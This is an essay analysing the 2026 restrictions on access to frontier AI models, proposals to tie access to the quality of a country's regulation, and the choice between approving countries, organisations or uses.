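The June order had a weak legal basis. Lutnick relied on an export law that his department had never used in this way, and four members of Congress from both parties couldn't tell which parts of it he was applying. By contrast, the EU's AI Act expressly allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model, and a provider can contest the decision in court.

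Anthropic also had very little notice. According to Sacks, officials asked it to act before they sent the letter, but Reuters reported that the administration first contacted the company that same Friday. Even China's Ant Group learned two days before its share listing that it would not go ahead. A few hours' notice would be reasonable during an attack, but no official said that one was under way.

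In its stated reasons, the government named a legal category of risk but not the facts that put Fable 5 in it. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was just as sudden, but the regulator told OpenAI what to change. Anthropic had to find out in private meetings what the government wanted.

Officials were inconsistent too. Other public models reportedly had the capabilities that worried the government about Fable 5, but they stayed on sale. Lutnick's letter also came ten days after a presidential order that promised a voluntary process. The letter didn't formally conflict with the order, because the order did not change the department's existing powers, but a developer who had read the order would not have expected to need a licence.

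The restriction was too short for a developer to plan around and could return at any time, so it is hard for a company to know which safety work would protect it. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release but still lost the model three days after launch. A developer might reasonably conclude that good relations with officials matter more than better safeguards.

The order's main strength was its speed. No other government had taken a leading model away from the public within days of its release, and if Fable 5 had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, a slower process could have allowed serious harm. The dispute also produced some lasting safety measures, including early government access to Anthropic's future models.

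American institutions opened the decision to public scrutiny that was absent in the Alibaba and Didi cases. Bloomberg published the letter within four days, a customer went to court within two weeks, and legislators questioned Kessler in public. None of this produced a ruling or a published assessment of the danger, but without it outsiders could not judge the episode.

### Whether foreign regulation counted

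No public evidence shows that any of the 2026 decisions depended on how well the recipient's country regulates AI. The June order treated users in Germany, where the EU's binding duties on frontier developers apply, the same as users in countries with no AI law. Britain lost access twice, although its public testing institute, AISI, is one of the strongest in the world. In October, about six weeks after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, Britain regained that access through diplomacy, without passing any new law.

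The Diffusion Rule came closest to considering the quality of a country's regulation. It favoured its top group partly because those governments had measures to stop advanced technology from leaking to rivals. Having such measures is one kind of regulatory quality, but it concerns export security and is weak evidence of whether a country can make an AI developer run its safety tests. The criteria for the partner lists might include something similar, but they are secret, so nobody outside the process can check.

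## Whether good regulation should earn a country access

There is a simple argument that the governments and companies that rationed advanced models in 2026 should have favoured countries that regulate AI well:

1. Advanced AI models can cause serious harm, for example by helping someone attack a power grid or build a biological weapon.
2. Some governments restrain AI developers and users better than others do.
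3. A model is less likely to cause serious harm in a country whose government restrains them well.
4. Countries that restrain them well should therefore get more access.

A country that restrains developers well may not restrain users well, which weakens the case for giving it access. A German engineer who uses an American model over the internet isn't training one. The EU's rules for providers can make the American company add safeguards, but if the engineer gets past them and attacks a bank, only the police and prosecutors can do much about it. A country's rules for developers matter far more if it imports chips, which it can use to train its own models, or a copy of a model's weights, from which anyone can remove the safeguards.

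### Certifying whole countries

The closest published version of the argument is *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack, 2023), which suggested that a few governments start an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards. The organisation would check whether each country's rules met the standards and whether the country enforced them. Certified countries would refuse goods that contain AI from uncertified ones, and could stop selling them AI chips. The full report, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, says the organisation would certify jurisdictions, "not firms or AI projects".

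The plan borrows from existing bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, which makes foreign banks warier of dealing with them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) applied the same idea to chips alone, proposing that a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier developers.

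Unlike the American decisions of 2026, certification has the advantage of letting a government find out what it has to improve. But inspectors would have to judge enforcement as well as legal texts, because rules can look strict on paper and achieve little, as happened with Gujarat's pollution audits.

Both plans also depend on chips being hard to replace. Belfield accepts that his plan would lose much of its point if developers found ways to train frontier models with much less computing power. Neither plan settles who may use a finished model that runs on someone else's servers.

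### Five criteria that people merge

People who call a country "trusted" may be judging it by any of five criteria.

| Criterion | Harm it addresses | Harm it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic government | A state uses AI to spy on or repress its own people | Thieves copy the weights from a careless democracy |
| Alliance | A rival's armed forces gain from the model | A friendly government uses it for repression |
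| Regulatory competence | Accidents and misuse that skilled officials could catch | Misuse that the government itself wants |
| Regulatory stability | A later government drops the safeguards | Harm that a weak but lasting rule allows |
| Security against theft or misuse | Spies or criminals get the weights or an approved account | Harm by the approved users themselves |

The United Arab Emirates is a close American partner with a capable government, but it isn't a democracy. One of its officials told Axios in July that it was very important to include "trusted partners and strategic partners" in decisions about access. Someone worried about Russian military intelligence could reasonably agree, but someone worried about the surveillance of dissidents would want to know much more about how the government planned to use the model.

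Democracies can fail on the other criteria too. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put India and Switzerland in its middle group, below America's closest allies. Being an ally hasn't guaranteed access either. Axios reported that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while Washington was restricting their access to models.

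### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combined several of these criteria in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had previously favoured laws that mainly required transparency, but now wanted governments to regulate frontier models as they do aircraft. Developers would have to let a qualified third party test any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

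The testers could be a government agency or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. The essay does not specify who would choose and pay private testers, though this made a great difference in Gujarat.

Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, help defend each other and reject the use of AI for repression. The coalition would later admit other countries willing to meet its standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join.

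He is specific about chips but gives no rule for which countries may use finished models. He presumably expects wide use, since he wants the benefits of AI to spread within the coalition and to developing countries. Under the essay's terms, a member could buy all the chips it wanted without gaining the right to use Mythos 5, and a non-member might use the model online without owning any advanced chips. This gap mattered almost at once, because the US Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models on 12 June.

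Restricting chips also works differently from restricting models. A country without enough chips will struggle for years to train its own models, whereas a country that uses an American model remotely depends on a service that the provider can monitor, change or switch off at any time.

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, treats the essay as commercial and political strategy. They argue that compulsory safety tests would cost Anthropic little extra, because it already spends heavily on testing, but would burden smaller rivals. They also see the talk of a democratic coalition as partly an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration.

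The point about rivals is fair for a start-up close to the compute threshold but weak for universities, which Yao and Guo also mention, because few of them train models near that size. They note that the coalition conflicts with Anthropic's need for customers around the world. That makes it an odd proposal to make purely for profit, though winning favour in Washington could still explain it. Yao and Guo also have a stake, because they work in China, the country that the chip controls are mainly aimed at. Whether an independent test before release would prevent harm doesn't depend on either side's motives.

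### Dangers that cross the coalition's borders

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, accepts Amodei's case for binding rules at home but objects to the international half of his argument. A biological weapon designed with a model's help would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. Inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, and some are in countries the coalition would exclude. Governments are also less likely to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan points out that developing countries, many of which have weak cyber defences and little spare hospital capacity, appear in Amodei's essay mainly as recipients of benefits.

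The points about inspection and consent are strong objections to a coalition that is meant to handle these dangers alone. The point about borders is less clearly an objection, because if a weapon made anywhere threatens everyone, the coalition has more reason to keep the best tools away from careless governments.

Ryan's preferred model is the nuclear age, when rivals as well as friends joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. But that treaty also makes access conditional. It offers help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons and let inspectors in, and it recognises five countries as nuclear powers. Amodei would also admit rivals that met the coalition's standards. He and Ryan disagree mostly about who writes those standards. Ryan would start with a United Nations process that gives the most exposed countries a central role.

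Ryan admits that verification is hard. In 2001 the United States abandoned a draft inspection system for biological weapons after a decade of work. A UN process on AI would face the same difficulty sooner, because in September President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

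### Who decides which countries count

If Anthropic had tried to favour democracies when it chose the first partners for Mythos Preview, it would have needed a cut-off for what counts as a democracy, and countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia fall near any reasonable one. It would also have had to judge allies whose elections were becoming less free, and perhaps to choose between two groups that both claimed to be a country's lawful government. A large autocracy might then have threatened a small democracy into sharing its access.

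A company has no standing to make these judgements, because the people affected can't vote its managers out. Favouring "defenders" over democracies doesn't avoid the problem, since someone still has to decide who counts as a defender. An American company may think first of the firms that run American infrastructure, while a minister in a smaller country would name that country's own cybersecurity agency.

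Still, a company with a dangerous model has to decide who can buy it, even if it decides to sell to everyone who can pay. It can at least use criteria that someone else wrote, publish them and let rejected applicants ask for a review. Under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, companies are already expected to check whether their products contribute to abuses. That gives a company grounds to refuse a particular police force without judging the country's elections.

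Governments have more standing to decide, but they can also make bad decisions. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, published in July, argued that elected leaders should decide how much risk to accept and leave specialists to judge each model, perhaps through industry bodies under government oversight, as in finance and electricity. This would make it harder for politicians to bargain with companies over individual releases. But such bodies would need protection from the conflict of interest that Boeing's employees faced when they checked their own company's aircraft.

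### What refusal costs

Refusing a country access can also cause harm. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for countries without frontier developers, argues that attackers will have AI nearly as good as the best through stolen models, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and freely downloadable systems. A hospital whose country failed a regulatory test would then have to defend itself against them with weaker tools. Companies could also use AI to produce more filings and legal challenges than the country's regulators could read. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that most countries without frontier models will by default get all the risks and few of the benefits.

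The ban in the June order, for example, covered people who defend computer networks in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out.

A country refused access can also use a different model. The Economist reported in July that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, already matched the best American models of the previous generation, and it expected restrictions to gain a year at most. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries afraid of losing American models may choose Chinese ones. Refusing access to a weakly regulated country to protect its people could therefore leave it using a model that no provider can monitor or withdraw.

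A few months' delay can still be worth having if defenders use it to repair software. It helps much less against biological weapons, because nobody can patch the human body in the same way. Amodei similarly says in a footnote that attackers may have a strong advantage over defenders in biology.

Leicht advises importing countries to bargain. They could offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual right to frontier models. If a company broke the contract, its data centre could lose its power supply. If Washington tried to restrict access, it would face angry American companies with money at stake. A country with spare electricity might benefit from this whether or not it regulated anything, so access would depend on bargaining power instead of safety. In *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay, Leicht also advises securing data centres so that American companies can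 run models abroad without fear of theft, which fits the safety argument better.

### Choose the harm, then rank the countries

Suppose a government decides to rank countries by regulatory quality anyway. Two invented states score as follows on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Capacity | Stability | Score with equal weights | Score with a weight of 0.8 on capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
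| State B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

If capacity has weight w and stability has weight 1 − w, State A's score is 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) and State B's is 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w). The scores are equal when w is 4/7, or about 0.57. State A ranks first when w is higher than that and State B when it is lower, so changing the weight can reverse the ranking even if neither country changes.

The right balance between strong enforcement now and rules that last depends on the harm, and an official who sets that balance before naming the harm favours one state without giving a reason. If an American company offers three months of online access to a model that is good at hacking, the main danger is that someone misuses it during those months. State A has the advantage here because its government can catch the culprit now, and it hardly matters whether its rules will survive the next election. If the company wants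 to keep a copy of the model's weights in a foreign data centre for ten years, State B has the advantage, because a later government could scrap the security rules while the weights were still there.

An average can also mask a low score with a high one. Thieves look for the weakest point, so the lowest score may be a better guide to the risk of theft than the average. State A's lowest score is 0.4, and State B's is 0.6. An exporter could require at least 0.5 on both measures, which would exclude State A however the measures are weighted.

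The scores would be rough. If State B's true stability were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the two states would tie at 0.65 with equal weights. The World Internet Conference report warns readers not to treat its assessment of countries' readiness as a ranking. It relies on public information, as most such assessments must. Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their mapping because many of those rules are unpublished, so an outsider can't tell a secret rule from a missing one. Those rules may matter a great deal for stopping foreign spies, so a public score would be least reliable where theft is the main worry.

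### Regulators with nothing to test

A country needs access to frontier models to learn how to test them. If only competent countries get access, they will keep learning while the others fall behind and fail the next assessment too. Business Standard describes Britain's AISI as the best-funded government-backed body of its kind, yet *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that it regained access only after lobbying by Britain's AI minister. A newer institute in a smaller country might not have a minister the White House would listen to.

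One option is to treat a regulator's access separately from everyone else's. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside testers. At the lowest level, testers can only question the model and read its answers, with little background information. At the middle level, they get partial access to its inner workings and substantial background information. At the highest, they get full access and comprehensive information. A new regulator could start at the lowest level and move up as it showed skill and kept the material secure.

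If a regulator with poor security had full access, thieves would have another place to look for the model weights. Testers could avoid this by working on the developer's own computers. A harder problem is that companies may not want a regulator to learn too much. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term, which makes it easier for a company to offer very little.

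Waiting also has a drawback. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Position Paper* that if today's models are less dangerous than later ones, researchers should study them closely now.

### If the United States took the test

The United States looks more like State A than State B. It has the NSA, CAISI and most of the world's frontier developers to draw expertise from. But its AI policies have been short-lived, from President Biden's executive order to the licence requirement for Anthropic's models. No federal law requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, and Butcher reports that President Trump thinks developers should largely police themselves.

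Security may be no better. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, said in October that AI companies' security would not stop "an adversarial country from stealing the models". If Irving is right, a hostile intelligence service can steal the models directly from the companies without having to find a poorly guarded copy abroad.

Theft and loss of control can both begin where developers train their models, and the leading developers train mostly in America. The argument that access should depend on good regulation therefore applies to the United States before it applies to any customer. The United States can't refuse itself models that its own companies have built, and a country with weak rules can still be right that another country would fail to protect a model's weights. But other governments have little reason to accept a test that the United States hasn't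 taken itself.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) proposes obligations for both Washington and its allies. Washington would tell allies what determines the level of AI they get, when it may restrict their access, and how they are protected from a sudden cut-off. Allies with better access would accept common security standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit what they pass on. The proposal would help allies plan and make the American side more stable, but it would not require American developers to test anything.

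### Countries, organisations or uses

In June, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models. A diplomat told Reuters that these partners could be countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. The distinction matters because ranking countries means treating a careful hospital and a reckless start-up in the same city alike.

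| Who or what gets approved | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A country | Diffusion Rule | Covers chips and weights that the exporter can no longer control | Ignores differences within the country |
| An organisation | Project Glasswing | Can reach careful users in badly governed countries | Favours large organisations with good contacts |
| A use | Fable 5's safeguards | Keeps harmless uses open to everyone | Attackers and defenders often make the same request |

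American export law has approved individual organisations for years. Under a programme that began in 2007, selected companies in China could receive some sensitive goods without a licence for each shipment if they accepted monitoring, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Washington could therefore trust a particular factory without trusting the Chinese government. But inspecting a factory abroad usually requires the host government's permission, so the country still matters. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests building tamper-resistant monitoring into AI chips, which would let the exporter check how buyers use them wherever they are. If that worked, the exporter would depend much less on the quality of the buyer's regulators.

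*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers of AI access that don't depend on a user's country. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously. Researchers would have to register and identify themselves to use stronger ones. Only vetted organisations with approved purposes could use frontier models.

Vetting takes time and contacts, which small organisations lack. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says a place in the American programme may be one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. Leicht fears that start-ups that cannot afford lawyers and lobbyists will never get full access. A published checklist and a deadline for decisions would reduce the advantage of larger organisations without making the vetting less strict.

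A provider that approves uses doesn't have to judge the applicant, but it has to guess what each request is for. A bank's engineer and an attacker may both ask a model to find the flaw in the same login page. Stricter filters block more attackers but also more engineers, as Anthropic found when it added a filter to Fable 5.

Whether to judge the recipient or its country depends on what the recipient could do with the access. Kembery and colleagues distinguish access by which part of a model someone gets, what they may do with it, and which group they belong to. If users can only put questions to a model, the provider stays in control, so a user's own record is more informative than the national average. Someone who holds the weights can copy them, remove the safeguards and ignore the provider, and only the local government could stop them. A hospital in a badly regulated country could therefore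 get online access based on its own security, but the country's government would have to show that it could guard a data centre before a developer stored weights there.
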